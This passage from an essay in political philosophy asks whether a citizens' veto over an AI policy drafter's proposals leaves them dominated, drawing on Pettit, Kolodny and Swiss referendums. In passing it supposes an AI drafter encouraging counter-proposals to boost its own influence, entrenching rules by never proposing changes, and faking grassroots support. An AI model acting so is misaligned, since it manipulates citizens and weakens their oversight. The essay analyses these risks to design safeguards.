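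As with rival drafters dividing money, another plan could always defeat the winner, which is called a majority cycle. Bochsler notes that researchers have documented few real majority cycles, but one occurred in Bern on 28 November 2004. The canton gave its employees automatic annual pay rises, and its parliament wanted to base all rises on performance. A committee backed by left-wing parties and unions proposed making half of each rise automatic and basing the other half on performance.

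| Comparison | Winner | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament's text against the status quo | Parliament's text | 51.6% |
| Citizens' text against the status quo | Status quo | 50.6% |
| Citizens' text against parliament's | Citizens' text | 51.1% |

Parliament's text became law because it was the only one to beat the status quo, although a majority preferred the citizens' text to it.

Bochsler suspects that strategic voting caused the cycle. The citizens' text was a compromise halfway between the other two options, yet the right-wing parties that wanted the full reform told supporters to rank it last. The citizens' text would have won if about 1,350 of the people who voted for the status quo over it had voted the other way.

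Gersbach, Casado Noguerales and Schenk (2024), in *A Better Cycle-Breaker for Swiss Democracy?*, propose that the middle option should win if there is a cycle. They show that if citizens vote honestly under this rule, no group can gain by coordinating a different vote. Bern would have adopted the compromise under this rule. The middle option is easy to identify for a single budget figure, but for a plan with many parts, someone other than the drafter should decide which text is in the middle.

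### Amendments that spoil a plan

Citizens might amend a transport plan to keep the new tram but remove the higher fares that pay for it. Opponents of a bill can also propose a "killer amendment", which makes the bill less popular so that it fails.

Suppose three citizens value a tram at 4, 2 and −3, so it would pass by two votes to one. An amendment would add an expensive tunnel in the second citizen's district, changing the values to −1, 3 and −4. The second citizen votes for the tunnel because they prefer the plan with it, and the third votes for it to defeat the tram. The amendment passes, and then the first and third citizens vote down the whole plan. If the second citizen foresees this and rejects the tunnel, the original tram plan passes.

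The city could avoid both problems by accepting only complete alternatives, each with its own funding, instead of changes to individual clauses. Citizens would then compare one coherent plan with another. But a resident who objects to one clause would have to write a whole budget, which makes a counter-proposal harder to produce and weakens the threat of one. AI could help residents with the drafting, though they would need the same cost data as the official drafter.

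### Organised groups

Counter-proposals also give organised groups a way to defeat good policies. Suppose a public-interest drafter proposes 65 because the bridges need repair. A group whose ideal is 20 can counter with 36, which is 14 points from the median citizen's ideal, while 65 is 15 points away. Unless voters learn about the bridges, 36 wins by 51 votes to 50. The group would fund this campaign if moving the policy 29 points closer to its ideal were worth more to it than the campaign's cost.

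AI may make such campaigns cheaper. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) argues that the difficulty of writing a legally sound initiative used to act as a filter, and that AI removes it. He also expects AI to find likely signatories and to create fake supporters to make a campaign look like a mass movement. This would favour groups that can pay for it. In the running example, though, cheaper organising also helps ordinary residents, because the drafter would have to reduce its offer from 80 to 60 if AI lowered the median citizen's cost from 30 to 10.

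Requiring more signatures doesn't necessarily keep organised groups out, because they are usually the best at collecting signatures. Altman's remedies include penalties for faking grassroots support and a compulsory debate period after an initiative qualifies and before the vote. The cash initiative reached the ballot three years after the committee submitted its signatures. A city can't delay an annual budget that long, so it would need a faster procedure for budget counter-proposals than for initiatives.

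### Floods of machine-written proposals

One person with a language model could submit thousands of counter-proposals, so drawing texts at random would offer little protection. If the city received one proposal at each whole number from 0 to 100, and one lobby submitted another 900 at 90, two randomly drawn texts would both be at 90 about four times in five.

Limiting how much each person can submit or sign works better than limiting the texts themselves. Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Stokel-Walker that an obvious way to stop flooding is to let every citizen say one thing. Swiss signature rules already slow down machines, because voters have to write their names by hand and local authorities check them against the electoral register. If each voter could also sign only one counter-proposal, Bern's threshold of 10,000 signatures among 700,000 voters would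 allow at most 70 onto the ballot, and a threshold of 5 percent would allow at most 20.

Even 20 counter-proposals could be too many. *Bounded Rationality and Voting Decisions* finds that Swiss voters from 1848 to 2009 were more likely to follow parliament's recommendations when they faced more referendums on the same day. If an AI drafter made the official recommendations, many counter-proposals could therefore increase its influence, which might give it a reason to encourage them.

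### Who controls the screening

Someone has to check signatures, reject invalid texts and perhaps combine similar ones. Software can help, and Italy's Senate uses it to group similar amendments. But Stokel-Walker points out that such a filter becomes part of the decision. Suppose residents submit texts of 50 and 75, and the software combines them under "higher spending" and puts only 75 on the ballot. A drafter that prefers 90 can then win with 74, which would have lost to 50.

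The drafter should therefore have no control over the filter. Switzerland doesn't fully follow this principle, because parliament judges the validity of initiatives that it may oppose. A city could give legal questions to a court and have election officials check the signatures.

If too many valid texts remained, a random panel of residents could choose which ones went on the ballot. In the running example, the median of a panel of 101 people would be within 10 points of the city's median about 19 times in 20. The panel would still depend on whoever explained the texts to it, so it should hear from each text's supporters as well as from independent staff. The rules could also let supporters put a rejected text on the ballot by collecting twice the usual number of signatures. That would give citizens a way around a mistaken panel, but groups with money and staff would find it easiest to use.

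## Whether a veto alone leaves citizens dominated

Suppose a city allows no counter-proposals, but its AI drafter happens to propose 50 every year, exactly what the median citizen wants, and citizens always approve it. They have no power to put 50 on the ballot themselves, but they have never needed it. One can fairly ask what they are missing.

Republican political theorists would say that citizens with only a veto lack part of their freedom even when the results are good, because those results depend on the drafter continuing to mean well. Whether this is right depends on whether a veto is enough to control the drafter's power.

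### The kindly master

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, traces the theory to ancient Rome, where *dominatio* meant a master's relationship to a slave. A slave whose kind master let him come and go for a lifetime was still unfree, because the master could have ended the arrangement at any time. Pettit's modern example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but chooses not to at election time, so the worker speaks only with the employer's permission.

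Freedom as non-domination requires that nobody has the power to interfere at will in a person's choices. *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes an earlier formulation of Pettit's, in which a person is free only if the doors are open and there is "no doorkeeper who can close a door".

Pettit defines interference broadly, to include removing an option, penalizing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. He mentions "something like agenda-setting" as a way to remove an option, and a drafter does this when it keeps 50 off the ballot.

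But he treats such power as a serious wrong only when it threatens people's basic liberties, such as speaking, moving home, working or making contracts. People have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. A drafter that wrote only the night bus timetable might pose no such threat, but one that writes every policy also writes the laws on speech, housing and employment.

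All governments interfere with people by making laws, so the theory would condemn every government if it did not exempt interference that people control. In *Guarding Against Imperium*, Dzoba gives the example of Ulysses, whose sailors refused to untie him from the mast as they passed the Sirens. Their refusal left his freedom intact because he had ordered it.

As Dzoba sets out Pettit's definition, to control a process, a people must have some influence over it and use that influence to give it a direction, so that their influence makes "a designed difference". Pettit (2013), in *Democratic control*, adds that the direction must be acceptable to the people, or at least to those who are prepared to live on equal terms with others. Their influence must also be effective and must not depend on the government's goodwill.

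### The argument against a bare veto

These definitions suggest an argument that a veto leaves citizens under the drafter's domination.

1. Anyone with the power to shape other people's options dominates them unless they control that power.
2. To control a power, people must give it direction as well as set limits on it.
3. A veto against a sole drafter only sets limits.
4. The drafter, or whoever configures it, therefore dominates the citizens.

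The argument applies to the public-interest drafter as much as to the one that wants 90. Pettit seems more lenient in some of his earlier writing. Axtmann (2019), in *Freedom and political form*, quotes him as saying that state power is not arbitrary if officials exercise it in a way that tracks the public's welfare and world-view. A public-interest drafter might do that without any control by citizens. But in the later version of his view that Dzoba describes, the powerful party must have no choice but to follow people's avowed interests, and a drafter that proposes 50 because it happens to want 50 does have a choice.

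### Whether an unused veto is a form of control

Citizens who hold only a veto still influence policy whenever the drafter proposes less than it otherwise would because it predicts a veto. This is Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions, and it makes the claim that a veto only sets limits the easiest to attack.

In *Dispersing Power within the State*, Pettit (2024) explicitly allows for this kind of control, which he calls virtual or standby control. People can act against officials but leave them alone as long as they are more or less happy with what the officials do, and the officials censor themselves in the meantime. Pettit considers this even more important than active control.

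However, people with standby control hold back because they are fairly content. Citizens who approve 80 may not be content, since most of the city would rather have 50 but a veto would only bring back 20.

Two drafters can face the same citizens, the same default of 20 and the same veto, yet pass different policies. The drafter that wants 90 passes 80, while a public-interest drafter that judges 50 best passes 50. The veto keeps both policies between 20 and 80, but the 30-point difference comes entirely from the drafters' aims, and citizens have no say over those.

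A defender of the veto could reply that tight enough limits amount to direction. The range of proposals that a majority will accept is 60 points wide if the default is 20, 20 points wide if it is 40, and only 4 points wide if it is 48. At 50, the drafter has no discretion left. This is a good reply for a policy that consists of one figure, and it makes the difference between limits and direction partly one of degree. But whoever chose a default of 48 did most of the directing, because the same veto with a default of 0 would let the drafter have its full 90.

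Citizens could also direct the drafter by refusing, as a group, to accept anything above 50. The drafter that wants 90 still prefers 50 to 20, so it would propose 50 if it believed them.

Pettit's account of collective action helps explain why this is difficult. He distinguishes a body such as a local council, which can make a new plan for whatever comes up, from a team such as beach lifeguards, who have ready-made plans for a few emergencies. He regards a democratic people as a team. Its constitution gives it plans for electing representatives or challenging officials, but no way to form a new plan to persecute one of its members. For the same reason, an electorate will struggle to agree on a bargaining position and stick to it. A political party or residents' association could organise a refusal, which would give citizens more than a bare veto.

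### Doubts about domination as a separate wrong

The philosopher Niko Kolodny doubts the argument's starting point. He objects, among other things, that if a mere power to interfere were enough for domination, no one could escape it, because other people could always band together against you. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) gives the example of students who could drive their professor from the classroom if they all decided to. If this counts as domination, it is too common to be worth complaining about.

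Pettit replies that an existing agent able to interfere is different from the mere possibility that such an agent might come to exist. The students have not organised themselves and don't expect to, so nobody currently has the power to remove the professor. Whether or not this reply works in general, an AI drafter with a proposal monopoly is an easy case, because the city's rules already give it the power to interfere.

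Kolodny would replace the complaint about domination with the complaint that nobody should have to live as another person's inferior. Pettit illustrates the difference with Nora and Torvald, the married couple in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. The law and culture of the time give Torvald power over his wife. Pettit argues that if Torvald meant entirely well, and perhaps even regretted having that power, Kolodny's complaint would disappear but the complaint about domination would remain, because Torvald would still have the power.

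In Kolodny's theory, only a human being can be someone's superior, so an AI can't make citizens its inferiors, but the people behind it can make citizens theirs. According to Kolodny, the state is "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people". He thinks one condition that can keep officials from being citizens' superiors is that everyone has an equal opportunity to influence how officials use their power. The referendum formally meets this condition, because each vote has the same chance of being decisive if every pattern of other votes is equally likely. But an official who writes the drafter's instructions has far more influence over the budget than any voter.

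Both theories therefore give citizens grounds to object when a transport department configures the drafter by itself. They differ about an AI that nobody can instruct or change any longer. Pettit's theory condemns its power if the AI counts as an agent, while Kolodny's has no complaint against the AI itself. (Kolodny also leaves open whether a state must give citizens equal influence at all, if it meets his other conditions.)

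Some critics go further and say only actual or attempted interference dominates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this suggestion to Marilyn Friedman, who worries that Pettit's theory makes loving parents and carers look like tyrants. On her view, a drafter that always proposes 50 does nothing wrong. The main difficulty is that people often escape interference by pleasing whoever could interfere. A neighbourhood might vote yes every year because it fears losing its share of the next budget. It is hard to call that neighbourhood free, even though the drafter never has to punish it.

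### Who dominates when an AI drafts

If only agents can dominate, as Pettit and most of his allies hold, then dominated citizens must be dominated by some agent, and the AI is one candidate. Pettit counts a system as an agent if it can reliably achieve a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representation of those circumstances. An AI drafter that cuts its offer from 80 to 70 when the default rises from 20 to 30 seems to qualify, whether or not it is conscious.

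Pettit also requires a dominator to be aware of its power. An AI drafter that forecasts which proposals will pass has the relevant information, but philosophers who think awareness requires a conscious mind would say the drafter has no will that citizens could be subject to.

In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow assumes that a superintelligent AI could dominate people and argues that its kindness would make no difference. "The pets of kind owners are still pets," he writes. Charles Sturt University's *Super-AI* reports a reply by another philosopher, Professor Luck. He argues that if life under such an AI were bad, the loss of freedom would not be the reason, provided that the AI gave people as much freedom as possible while keeping the ability to interfere for the right reasons.

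Even if Luck is right, citizens would need a way to tell whether they had the right kind of agent, and their voting record isn't enough to show that. A city's drafter also has much less power than Sparrow's superintelligence, since citizens can at least veto its proposals.

The people who control the AI are more obvious candidates for the dominating party. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) treats domination as something one person does to another through an AI system, for example by deciding what information a social media platform shows people during a campaign. In the city, this power may be divided. A developer can retrain the model, a department can rewrite its instructions, and the council can cancel the contract. If the department alone can change the drafter's aim from 50 to 90, it controls the 30-point difference between the resulting outcomes.

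For Pettit, people have the power to interfere only if they are aware that they can. Suppose a clerk could raise the budget by 30 points by rewording one instruction but does not know this. The clerk has the means to interfere but, in Pettit's sense, not yet the power. Oddly, an audit that revealed the effect would give the clerk that power, though it would also give citizens a chance to guard against it.

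Training the AI to be trustworthy doesn't settle whether citizens are dominated either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit holds that powerful people can't reduce domination through self-restraint, only through outside checks or an inner block as disabling as a deep-seated neurosis. Training might conceivably create such a block, so that the model could not write a discriminatory law even if instructed to. Whoever could retrain or replace the model would then hold the remaining power.

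There may also be cases where no particular person is in charge. The encyclopedia describes warehouses where algorithms assign work and cut the hours of people who fall short, and workers typically cannot contest the decisions. Some philosophers, including Dorothea Gädeke and Rafeeq Hasan, think social structures themselves can dominate, while Pettit and his allies say structures only help agents to do so. In *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, Maas applies Pettit's account to seemingly innocent AI systems and argues that they dominate citizens whose basic liberties increasingly depend on them.

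This dispute matters less for citizens than it might seem. Pettit points out that people can have a valid complaint even when no offender is to blame, if someone could put things right. The council that gave an AI the sole right to propose laws could do so, even if nobody on the council or at the developer wanted to dominate anyone.

### Complaints that a majority veto leaves unanswered

The argument so far has treated citizens as a single body, but the veto belongs to a majority, and minorities and individuals have separate complaints.

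In the earlier example of three districts sharing a fund, the drafter wins by giving two of them slightly more and the third nothing. Residents of the third district vote no and lose. If this happens every year, they become what IEET, an institute for technology ethics, calls a "sticky minority" in its discussion of Pettit's theory. A majority consistently outvotes them, so they have little control over the government. The veto gives each of them one vote, but *On the People's Terms*, Pettit's book on democracy, calls for an equal and effective share in control.

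A veto alone may even increase the danger to minorities. Kolodny objects that a people strong enough to check the state could also dominate individuals. Pettit answers that the people have no plan for doing so, just as drivers can act together to avoid collisions by following the rules of the road but have no shared plan for attacking cyclists. An AI drafter can supply such a plan. If it puts a budget on the ballot that gives nothing to one of three districts, the other two can pass it simply by voting yes.

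Pettit relies on the rule of law to prevent such discrimination. Laws should be general, fairly stable and the same for everyone, and independent courts should enforce these requirements. The third district could then challenge the budget without winning a vote. An AI drafter could operate under the same constraints, but a referendum doesn't create them.

An individual's complaint is different. Suppose the city decides to build a prison behind someone's house. The city can't give every resident a veto over such decisions, because it could then never build anything that somebody disliked. Pettit's standard is whether the resident has good reason to regard the decision as "just tough luck", meaning that the system, working properly, would have produced it even if the authorities were neither hostile nor indifferent to that resident.

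The same test applies to the city's budget. A citizen who wants 20 will dislike a budget of 50, but can put it down to tough luck if most citizens prefer 50 to any other figure. A budget of 80 is harder to accept as tough luck, because it reached the ballot through the aims of the drafter, or the department behind it, which wanted 90 and cared what citizens wanted only as far as it needed their votes. Under the same rules, a drafter with a different aim would have produced a budget of 50.

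### Elected legislatures also draft for citizens

Most citizens of democracies also leave lawmaking to others, in their case elected legislators, and in many countries they can't veto individual laws. In this respect, citizens who can veto an AI's drafts have more power than those voters do.

The Roman republic divided lawmaking in a similar way, but the people's veto was part of a much larger set of controls. As Pettit describes it, only a magistrate could propose a law, and the people voted on it in an assembly. The people also elected the magistrates. Two consuls shared the highest office, ten tribunes heard citizens' appeals against official actions, and courts of up to a hundred citizens decided guilt or innocence.

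Elections give citizens some influence over the direction of policy because they can compare drafters before giving one power. Suppose two candidates compete for the right to configure the AI. One wants a budget of 90 and the other wants 60. If the default is 20, voters can expect a budget of 80 from the first and 60 from the second. Of the 101 citizens, 70 prefer 60, so the second candidate wins. Neither candidate offers the median citizen's ideal, but policy ends up 20 points closer to it than under a permanent drafter that wants 90.

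This works better if candidates can keep their promises. Pettit contrasts Australia, where a governing party has to vote together or risk losing office and so can commit itself to a programme, with the United States, where legislators vote as they wish and a party can offer little more than a brand. An AI drafter could in principle keep its promises more reliably than either country's parties, if the winner's instructions were published and could not be changed in secret.

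Elections have another benefit that a veto may not provide. Pettit (2024), in *Democracy*, concedes that elections may not select the best people, but argues that they commit everyone involved to the freedoms people need to contest government, such as free expression and association. A permanent AI drafter never has to campaign for office, so neither it nor the department behind it has the same stake in keeping those freedoms.

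A veto still gives citizens some control between elections. If the winning candidate promised 60 but wanted 90, a legislature with no referendum could adopt 90. With a veto and a default of 20, citizens could hold it to 80 until the next election.

### Critics who think editing is too weak

Some critics of Pettit's model of democracy share his dislike of domination but think he gives ordinary citizens too little power, even over human officials. Their objections apply more strongly to an AI drafter, because a veto alone gives citizens only a small part of what Pettit asks for.

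Dzoba argues that elected legislators have a kind of influence that other citizens lack, so an equal vote at elections doesn't mean equal influence over laws. Pettit's model also doesn't guarantee that citizens' influence will move legislation in the direction they want. Dzoba would make it easier for people without money to enter the legislature, and would give ordinary citizens ways to check legislators and affect laws more directly. Citizens facing an AI drafter could not become legislators at all. Pettit is less attached to his institutional model than to the theory behind it, and Dzoba quotes him as accepting that a radically different model might be better.

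Axtmann argues more sweepingly that Pettit has taken the people out of democratic theory as a force that can transform society. In his view, Pettit inherits a distrust of ordinary people from thinkers he admires, such as James Harrington, who wanted "a good aristocracy" to manage debate because he thought debate among the people would lead to anarchy. Axtmann also quotes Pettit's slogan "No democratization without depoliticization".

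An AI that writes every policy would take depoliticisation much further than Pettit does. He wants experts and independent bodies to handle some decisions, but he also wants citizens to elect legislators, organise protests and challenge officials in court. If Axtmann is right that even Pettit's system leaves the people too passive, removing elections and counter-proposals would leave them with almost no part in deciding what their city should become.

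*The Limits of Popular Control over Government* argues that popular control can't prevent government from dominating citizens. If so, every state dominates its people to some extent, and an AI drafter is not uniquely objectionable. But it would still matter how much power each arrangement leaves outside citizens' control.

### What would give citizens control

One way to measure this is to compare the two drafters again under different rules, with the median citizen's ideal still at 50. The more the result depends on the drafter's preferences, the less citizens control it.

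| Rules | Drafter that wants 90 | Drafter that judges 50 best | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto only, default of 20 | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Veto only, default of 40 | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Veto with a citizens' fallback of 48 | 52 | 50 | 2 |
| Default of 20, rival drafter that wants 70 | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Default of 20, rival drafter that wants 30 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Default of 20, median citizen can counter-propose at a cost of 10 | 60 | 50 | 10 |

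In this example, a well-chosen fallback does almost as well as an opposed rival. But it works because a citizens' body wrote it, so citizens are already doing more than vetoing. A fallback also helps only with subjects for which somebody has written one, and it does little for the district that a majority is willing to leave out. Only initiatives let citizens raise a subject that every official drafter ignores.

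A more direct solution might be for citizens to vote to instruct the AI to propose whatever the median citizen would want if well informed, but this initial control may not last. *democracy setup and control* (2007), a blog post about Pettit's views on citizens' assemblies chosen by lot, makes a similar point. Pettit counts these assemblies as a form of popular control because people set them up expecting them to reflect the population's views. The post objects that the population has no further influence over an assembly's decisions once it exists.

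Giving an AI its instructions through a single referendum would create the same problem. Ulysses knew what he was asking for and gave orders for only one short stretch of sea, whereas citizens would be giving instructions meant to last for years, in words that the AI might interpret in unexpected ways. They would need regular votes on the instructions, independent tests of whether the AI follows them, and the right to replace it if it doesn't.

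Being able to replace the drafter and vote regularly on its aims would give citizens the most control over the overall direction of policy. Rival texts would let them correct particular proposals and omissions. Individuals and minorities would still need courts, because each of these remedies can leave the final decision to a majority.

The rules on signatures, fallbacks and the AI's replacement also need protection. If the AI wrote every policy, it would write these rules too, and it could keep a bad one in place by never proposing a change. Pettit thinks that people must control the framework of government as well as those who govern, and suggests referendums that citizens can start themselves, with protection against lobbying. A city could let others propose changes to these rules even if only the AI could draft ordinary policy.

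All these remedies depend on citizens understanding the drafter's work well enough to judge it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theorists of government have taken for granted that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. If an AI drafter were far more capable than the people reviewing it, citizens might have the right to replace it but not know whether its successor was any better.
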